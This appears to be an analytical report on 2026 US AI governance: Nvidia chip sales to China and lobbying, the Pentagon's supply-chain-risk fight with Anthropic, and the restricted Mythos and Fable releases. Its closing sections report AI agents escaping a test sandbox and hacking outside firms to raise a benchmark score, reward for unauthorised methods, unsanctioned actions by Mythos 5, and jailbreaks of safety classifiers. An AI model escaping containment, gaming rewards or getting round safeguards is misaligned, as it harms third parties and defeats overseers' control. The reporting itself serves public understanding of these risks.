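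Under new licensing rules the same month, officials were to judge each application for such sales on its merits instead of presuming they would refuse it. Among other conditions, an independent laboratory had to test the chips, sales to China could not exceed half of Nvidia's sales of the same chip to American customers, and buyers had to promise not to use the chips for military purposes. At a House hearing the next day, Pottinger said the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, while the White House's top technology adviser defended them, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

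The timing of Huang's White House visit suggests that lobbying mattered, but the administration had other reasons to allow the sales. It wanted the money, according to Teter. It was also trying to improve relations with China, and Trump said that President Xi Jinping had responded positively to the decision. White House officials were reportedly impressed by Huawei, Nvidia's main rival in China. They concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, according to a report quoted by the House Select Committee on China (2025) in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

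That comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because Huawei's system uses 384 chips and Nvidia's uses 72. If the two systems perform equally, each Huawei chip does less than a fifth as much work as an Nvidia chip. Huawei can compensate by using more chips, but only if it can make enough of them, so its production matters more than the comparison between systems. The officials also considered estimates of that production, and Pottinger disagreed with them about it.

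### Who drafted the conditions

In early 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, sent proposed security conditions for H200 buyers to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, combined the buyers' edits into a single position and, at Kessler's request, presented it on a call with several US agencies. This account comes from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the committee's Republican majority.

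In its heading for this episode, the committee says that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions. They had a chance to, but regulators often ask an industry whether proposed terms are workable, and a buyer's edit matters only if the government accepts it. A comparison of Kessler's draft with the final licences would be the strongest evidence, because it would show what the buyers got removed.

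The testimony suggests that cloud companies cared most about checks on their own customers. Representative Ro Khanna asked about a reported Nvidia proposal to apply some screening requirements only to purchases of $1 billion or more. According to Evans, Teter could not recall the final threshold, but said cloud companies might reject the terms if they had to check smaller users more closely. Teter also did not know of any checks Nvidia had made inside China on where delivered chips ended up, and could not recall whether the licences required any.

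The Chinese companies also asked Nvidia to use two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, as go-betweens. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, called both "fake companies" and suspected them of being fronts for smuggling. The New York Times found their offices empty. When lawmakers raised the smuggling reports, Teter questioned whether it mattered if chips were diverted within China. Such diversion matters a great deal if the conditions are meant to keep the chips away from the Chinese military.

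Export enforcement officials were much less open with Nvidia than the officials setting the sales conditions were. Teter also asked them about their investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and Nvidia customer suspected of helping to get restricted chips to China. They replied that it would be "highly unusual" to discuss an ongoing investigation.

### What the licensing records contain

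On November 19, 2026, Mast's committee published the licensing records under a legal exception to their confidentiality. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr gives the exact number as 879,868, about 26% of the request. The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and a comparable chip from its American rival AMD, for export between December 2025 and May 2026.

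| Buyer highlighted by the committee | Chips approved | Share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |

Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported that all four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. Together they received 31% of the approvals. Tencent and Alibaba also train their own AI models, so the licences could directly affect who competes with the American developers. The committee singled out these four buyers for their military designation, and they may not be the four largest. ByteDance also had approval.

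Chris McGuire, a former US official, called the share going to listed companies "astonishing" and doubted that the department had seriously reviewed the licences. Part of this criticism is unfair, because the Pentagon added some of the companies only after BIS had approved their licences. The risk assessments are harder to excuse, because Nvidia and AMD stood to profit from the sales and rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application.

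Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, defended the process by saying that BIS had approved only about one chip in four. But a low approval rate is weak evidence of strict review, because buyers who expect a cut may ask for more than they need, and applications that BIS has not approved may still be pending. Rasgon also called shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market, but their importance for security depends on how much they would add to China's own supply.

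### How many chips arrived

An approved chip may never leave the warehouse. The published accounts of H200 deliveries look contradictory, but most of them describe different dates.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the account | H200 deliveries to China |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement | None sold |
| May 11 | Licensing records | Approved but not shipped |
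| July 14 | Jeffrey Kessler | "Very few", a "trivial" number |
| November 17 | Nvidia's quarterly results | $2.4 billion in revenue from H200 and related chips |
| November 19 | Nvidia's spokesman | Shipments since stopped |
| December 2 | Tim Teter | A relatively small number before shipments stopped |

Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports Peters's statement, and Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports Kessler's. The $2.4 billion in revenue that Inquisitr reported is the hardest to reconcile with the rest, because it is not trivial. But Nvidia's quarter ran from roughly August to October, so most of the deliveries could have come after Kessler spoke.

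If each chip sold for $30,000, a price chosen only for illustration, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, or 9% of the 879,868 approved. "Relatively small" could be a fair description by that comparison, even if 80,000 chips would be enough for some very large training runs. The total would be lower if much of the revenue came from the "related" chips.

China probably limited deliveries more than the American approval process did. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told CNBC that sales had been low because Beijing had not authorised the imports. American officials had approved far more chips than China accepted, so the small number of deliveries is poor evidence that they were cautious.

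### The lobbying campaign and its opponents

Teter also helped direct a nearly $10.5 million lobbying effort by the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group on whose board he had long served. The campaign urged federal lawmakers to let the industry keep selling technology to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026). CBS's sources said Teter spoke to government officials, including Lutnick, several times a day. According to Legis1, which tracks Congress, Nvidia spent $3.46 million on in-house lobbying in 2025, more than half of it in the third quarter.

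These sums are small compared with what was at stake. Nvidia could have made as much as $50 billion from AI chip sales to China in a year, according to *Nvidia Comes Out Swinging as Congress Weighs Limits on China*. The association's campaign cost about two cents for every $100 of those potential sales. Stigler's theory predicts that an industry will invest in politics when the reward is this large and the cost to any one voter is hard to see.

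Nvidia's clearest success was in Congress, where lawmakers left the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defence bill in December 2025. The Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia had attacked the proposal, which had Republican sponsors, as the product of "A.I. doomers". Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) described the omission as a massive lobbying win.

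Administration officials were divided over the sales. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, trade representative Jamieson Greer and Lutnick were among the advisers who had persuaded Trump not to approve Blackwell sales. Lutnick was on the other side in the later disputes. Kessler pressed BIS staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

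*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites anonymous sources who said that Trump had approved action three times and that Lutnick had stalled it. If they are right, Lutnick, a member of Trump's own cabinet, was the main obstacle to new limits by late 2026, and the president was not deferring to Nvidia. The account would also suit an administration that wanted to avoid blame for the sales.

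### The November rule and the president's call for Huang's return

On November 16, 2026, BIS filed an interim rule on remote access to chips. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips had often been able to rent them in foreign data centres, because the chips never entered China. The rule requires a licence for chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States.

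The law firm says the rule took effect on November 19, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says it takes effect in 90 days. The later date may apply only to the restrictions on data centres.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An agency rarely announces that other officials wrote its rule. The wording supports the reports that Lutnick's department had resisted, and it identifies the two offices that overruled the department.

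The rule came when chip sales were front-page news. Huang had resigned on November 12 over a personal scandal, and politicians from both parties were demanding tighter controls. This fits Culpepper's argument about public attention. Trump may already have wanted the rule, as Caputo and Curi's sources say, but the scandal made it much harder to keep delaying it.

Nvidia's board announced on November 17 that it did not intend to bring Huang back. Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pressed the directors to reinstate him, and the board did so by November 23, according to Lau and colleagues. By lobbying the directors, Trump did not leave the choice of chief executive to the company. Yet Huang's friendship with Trump evidently did not guarantee him the policy he wanted. Huang had led the push for H200 sales, and one week before Trump intervened for him, the administration had issued a rule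 that could cause Nvidia to lose customers.

### Would sales keep China dependent?

Wccftech's *House CCP Committee's Chair* reports that Huang argued the United States should put its technology back into China. The argument depends partly on software, because developers who use Nvidia's chips write programs for Nvidia's software, and moving those programs to another company's chips takes time and money. Under this argument, if American rules keep Nvidia out, Chinese developers will switch to Huawei, which will then have the revenue to improve its chips and may eventually sell them around the world. If Nvidia stays, China's AI industry will go on relying on an American supplier.

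This argument has some merit. Export controls give a foreign rival a protected market, and the United States can threaten to cut off supplies only if the other country is buying them. But the benefit of selling comes slowly, while each chip adds to China's computing power as soon as it is in use. Huawei's limited production also weakens the argument. If China will buy every chip Huawei can make for the next few years, Nvidia's sales will add to Huawei's instead of replacing them.

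China's government can also prevent the dependence by telling companies not to buy the chips. If it does, Huang's policy fails, but the chips stay out of China, so his opponents' worst fears don't come true either. The danger is that Beijing allows enough imports to help its developers catch up while still guaranteeing Huawei a market. American officials can't rule that out by setting licence conditions.

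### Which companies get their way

Anthropic opposed Nvidia's chip sales to China. It had already objected to the H20 sales, and in January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling China the newly approved chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He did so even though Anthropic trains models on Nvidia's chips and Nvidia had agreed two months earlier to invest up to $10 billion in the company. Microsoft, another large Nvidia customer, had publicly supported the GAIN AI Act.

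Each company's position suits its business. Nvidia earns more if Chinese companies can bid for its chips. Anthropic and Microsoft would face weaker competitors and less competition for scarce supplies if Chinese companies couldn't. Either side's security argument could still be right, but a government can't rely on companies to tell it what the national interest is.

Large companies disagreed about the sales, so some large company would have wanted whatever the administration did. This makes the claim that "companies decide" too vague to be useful here. In December 2025 Nvidia got the decision it wanted on the H200, and in November 2026 the administration adopted the kind of restriction that Anthropic favoured. Capture could explain the first decision, since Nvidia had excellent access and its buyers edited the conditions. But Carpenter and Moss would also require proof that the sales harmed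 the public interest, and the dispute over Huawei is about whether they did.

Regulatory capture explains the second decision poorly, because Nvidia had far more access to the Commerce Department than Anthropic did. Rivalry with China explains it better, along with a scandal that made delay embarrassing. The government had the power to refuse sales throughout, and it used that power on the H20, Blackwell and rented chips. Nvidia exerted influence by persuading officials not to use that power, which worked only while officials who agreed with Nvidia were in charge of the issue.

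The dispute was only about chips for China. Neither Nvidia nor Anthropic asked the government to limit how many chips American developers could buy or what they could train with them. The November rule exempts many American-owned data centres in the five newly restricted countries. A government can therefore overrule the world's leading chip company on exports without placing new limits on its own frontier developers.

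## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, the Trump administration tried to force Anthropic, a US frontier AI developer, to change its terms of access. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to permit two uses. The department then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and federal courts have disagreed about whether the department acted lawfully.

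### The contract and the ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) is the fullest public account of the dispute and sets out the facts that neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, in March 2025, and that July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

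Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans and could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude. The Pentagon had accepted the bans, and had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

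In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

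Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the wording. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting duty, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because designating Anthropic a supply chain risk implies that it endangers national security, while invoking the Act implies that it is essential to national security.

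Anthropic refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had been the first frontier company to put models on the government's classified networks. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

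### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours, without the constraints Anthropic had wanted. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Amodei was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract, but Hegseth's January order does suggest that any company signing a new AI contract would have to accept the lawful-use wording.

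By June, the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). About 90% of its classified AI work had moved elsewhere by September 10 (Constantin, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, 2026). By early October, the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

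Anthropic's bargaining position was greatly weakened because its rivals were willing to sell. The department lost access to a model it valued, but it could still get frontier AI without accepting Anthropic's terms. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two bans, Hegseth would have had to accept them, use a weaker model, or try to compel a company to supply him.

### What a supply chain risk designation does

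The designation lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because its product might be used to attack them. Hegseth used two laws, and the difference between them largely explains why Anthropic won one case and lost the other.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Congress passed it after a 2010 warning about attacks on military systems | Congress passed it in 2018 |
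| The risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, as the appeals court read it |
| Where Anthropic could sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Judge Lin set the designation aside on August 27 | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion on September 25 |

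Before excluding a supplier under Section 3252, the defense secretary must:

1. Consult procurement officials. The department's own regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.
2. Conclude in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.
3. Notify committees of Congress and explain the decision.

Hegseth announced the result before the risk assessment, a four-page memo dated March 2. The memo came from Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Lin found nothing in the department's records about which milder measures the department had considered.

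Hegseth had announced that contractors could not buy Claude even for unrelated work, but neither law lets the secretary forbid this. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the formal letter of March 4 covered customers only when they used Claude directly in contracts with the department.

In practice, the label worried customers well outside that group. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a non-defence agency. Even in October, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor may find it cheaper to give up a product than to prove that nobody used it on military work.

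Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of total revenue in 2026. The original contract was worth at most about $100 million a year, so Anthropic stood to lose much more from its other business than from the contract. These forecasts are Anthropic's own. The company raised $65 billion in the second quarter, but Lin had blocked most of the measures by then, so the fundraising does not show that the company could have withstood them.

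### Why the courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her, including Trump's order to federal agencies. On April 8, while the United States was fighting Iran, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military purchases during a war.

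The department's case changed during the lawsuits. Michael first warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the department was running it, and the government did not rebut this evidence. Government lawyers then argued that the company might tamper with the next version. Lin replied that the department and its cloud providers tested each version before approving it, and that the department had not explained why this would not be enough.

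In August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair hearing, and had misused Section 3252, since the company was not an adversary attempting sabotage. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on March 4, a day after the formal designation, to say they were "very close" to a deal.

After the August ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was right, because Lin's ruling did not cover the 2018 law.

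The D.C. Circuit then ruled 2 to 1 for the department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive and "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson objected that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

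The rulings are compatible on the statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But they conflict on motive. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

The evidence supports part of each view. Hegseth threatened the designation over the contract term on February 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal, which favours the D.C. Circuit's explanation. But Amodei had already been criticising military uses of AI in an essay and an interview, and Michael's memo gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. Refusing a term explains why the department would stop buying Claude, but it does not explain well why the department would tell every defence contractor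 to stop doing unrelated business with the company.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion remains in force unless the full court, the Supreme Court or the department reverses it.

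### Who should decide on lawful military uses?

The government's main argument is about democratic authority. Voters elect a president to command the armed forces, and Congress makes the laws that limit what those forces may do. Amodei is unelected, so if his company forbids a lawful use, it replaces the judgement of accountable officials with its own. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, Thayer (2026) adds a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military that depends on an AI supplier can't plan properly if that supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

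Two incidents concerned officials. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic had suggested the department call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. Commanders could hardly rely on such calls during combat. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's role in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and there is no evidence that the company tried to stop it.

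Anthropic made two arguments for its bans. The first, a technical one, was that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons without a human, and that the company knew the model's failures best. A supplier that thinks its product will fail in a way that kills people has a good reason not to sell it for that purpose, even if the sale would be legal. The department could answer that it tests weapons itself and can judge how much risk to accept in a war.

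The second argument was about values. Amodei argued that existing surveillance law "was not written to address" AI's ability to combine scattered records into a detailed picture of millions of people. If he is right, "all lawful uses" offers less protection than it seems to. But fixing an outdated law is Congress's job. A company's refusal is a weak substitute because it binds only that company, and its rivals did not insist on the same terms.

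These arguments conflict less than the public dispute suggests. Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Lin also accepted that the department was free to choose its suppliers. The government's argument about democratic authority is a strong reason to buy from another company, but it doesn't justify penalising a supplier for declining unless the country has no other supplier.

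The dispute also counts against the claim that the industry has captured the administration. *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (Jones, 2026) sets out the objections of CCIA, the technology trade group that had campaigned for overriding state AI laws. The administration went ahead even though CCIA, three other trade groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google had supported Anthropic in court.

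### Control of use and control of development

Deciding what a customer may do with a finished model, such as whether the military may use Claude in an autonomous weapon, is different from deciding whether and how to build one. Development decisions include whether to start a training run, how much compute to devote to it, and how much safety testing must come before release. A government could win every dispute over use and still have no say in whether a company trains a dangerous model.

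The Pentagon sought control over how Anthropic's models were used. The contract dispute concerned only the terms of access, the last of the six decisions between planning a model and releasing it. In the negotiations Lin described, the department did not ask to approve Anthropic's training runs, see its plans for future models or delay a release. It tested new versions of Claude before using them, but it did so as a customer deciding whether to accept a product.

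The distinction becomes less clear when training determines what a model refuses to do. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A military customer could meet similar refusals even without a contractual ban, because the developer had trained the model to avoid certain tasks.

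Training therefore became part of the government's case. Michael's memo cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic could not access a deployed model, but noted that the department would need new versions, which Anthropic would train. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). That concern applies to every frontier developer, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than other frontier models.

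Even so, the department dealt with this risk by excluding Anthropic, which left the company free to train the next Claude as it liked. But if Claude's training had made it refuse military tasks, an order under the Defense Production Act to supply it without restrictions could have required Anthropic to retrain it. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the act, so no court ruled on whether it would allow such an order.

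The dispute could still affect AI development through the market. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes the department's early use of "military-tuned" frontier models from other suppliers. A company that wants such contracts now has a reason to train the versions it sells to the military to refuse fewer requests, particularly if the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law survives. This pressure would make models more permissive, but it would not make developers test them more thoroughly or train them more slowly.

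The government's treatment of Anthropic's Mythos model shows that the dispute had little to do with AI development. Anthropic had decided on its own to train Mythos and withhold it from the public, and had chosen who could have it. In April, while the department was defending the designation in court, senior White House officials held talks with Amodei about working together on the model, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly starting to use it.

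## How companies set the pace and terms of release in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic decided who could use its most dangerous model, and US agencies had to negotiate for access. In June, the government forced a newer version off the market three days after its release. Over the rest of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed training several times, and they chose when to stop, what to keep running and when to start again.

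### Who could use Mythos

On April 7, Anthropic revealed that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws that software companies had missed for almost two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic kept the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing, which let about 50 organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything as capable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the partners.

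Anthropic chose the partners, and several US agencies were not among them. By April 16, some had asked the White House budget office whether they could use Mythos. The office said it was looking into the matter, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Trump's February ban on Anthropic's products probably caused part of this delay, although a judge had since blocked the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that Amodei went to the White House on April 17, while the administration was seeking wider access. The National Security Agency (NSA) was using the model by the end of April.

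Anthropic already had a testing agreement with the US government, but the two sides seem to have worked out a policy for models like Mythos only after Mythos was announced. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, Anthropic wrote that it had worked closely with officials on their approach for the past ten weeks. That work would have begun in late April, about two weeks after the public learned of Mythos.

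In late April, the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. Officials worried that Mythos could be misused and that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported Anthropic's reply that compute was "not a constraint". On June 2, after several weeks of work with the government and others, the company announced about 150 new partners in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). This was more than twice the number the White House had opposed, so the objection probably delayed the expansion without reducing it.

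Anthropic did not fully control who could use Mythos, either. The Next Web reports that a small group from a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release.

### General release and the June order

Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on June 9. It sold the model as Claude Fable 5, a version for general use with strong safeguards, and as Claude Mythos 5, a version for Glasswing partners with fewer safeguards. The main safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that checked for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model answered it. Anthropic estimated that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

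The underlying model was still dangerous, so the decision to release it depended on how well these safeguards worked. Outside hackers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a whole class of forbidden behaviour, and found none. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in only a brief period of testing. Anthropic released the model despite this result, which it disclosed in its launch announcement.

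On June 12, the US government issued an export control order that barred foreign nationals, including those working for Anthropic in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone. According to *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, this was the first time the US government had ordered a company to restrict access to one of its models.

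Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. Anthropic answered that weaker models, including some from its competitors, could find the same flaws. In one case, Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too. If so, this technique gave attackers almost nothing new. But the Center for AI Safety pointed out that Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, which made any easy way around them a national security concern. Three days after the launch, officials could not know whether the next technique would give attackers more dangerous capabilities.

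The government lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to new models, computing power for their tests and technical staff to work with. The company had complained about the order but conceded nearly every point.

In April, Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argued that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos widely. The June order suggests this was wrong about the United States, but it also showed that export law is poorly suited to stopping a release. The order targeted foreigners, took effect only after customers had started using the model, and cut off Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users.

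### OpenAI's missed warnings

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble almost two months before the company told the public.

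| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages on an improvised board and going online without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided not to stop the test |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed the break-ins |
| August 18 | OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks |
| August 26 | OpenAI published a technical report that revealed the earlier warnings |

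Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives the dates of the warnings. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded its models in training for getting results by unauthorised means, which may have taught them to repeat the behaviour. The company conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models, like OpenAI's, had broken into outside systems during tests. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its cyber tests, 17 of them apparently by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The institute learned of these actions directly because it was running the tests, but outsiders depended on OpenAI's own account of what happened inside the company.

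Only OpenAI could realistically have ordered a halt on June 27, because only its employees knew about the alert. After July 21, federal officials had more options. The June order had covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so a similar order could have disrupted OpenAI's internal research as well as its sales. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that the government could make American companies slow down "with essentially no further preparation". No court has tested this, and export law might not cover a training run that only Americans worked on.

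Other authorities had less power. California and New York cannot order a halt, but Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and other states asked it to preserve documents. The EU gained powers in August to inspect models, fine their developers and restrict sales in Europe, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report carried by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Lieu, a California Democrat, was promoting the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July that would require companies to be able to shut down their models. In September, the White House chose to negotiate a voluntary accord with the companies.

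### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. During the pause, the company isolated its research systems better and expanded its monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on August 18. Smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued.

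On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and delayed the model's release. Altman wrote that OpenAI needed "a little longer", but "hopefully not too long", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

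Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. The pause is good evidence that a voluntary commitment can change what a company does. Acting on the commitment also took a lot of computing power, since OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much as the work being monitored. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the first tests and decided what would count as a sufficient fix.

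OpenAI eventually put Astra on sale. In late September, it withheld an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. By December, customers could use GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic announced around the start of September that it, too, had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July, one of them during a British government test, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Mythos 5 had continued to treat its environment as a simulation despite evidence that it was connected to the live internet.

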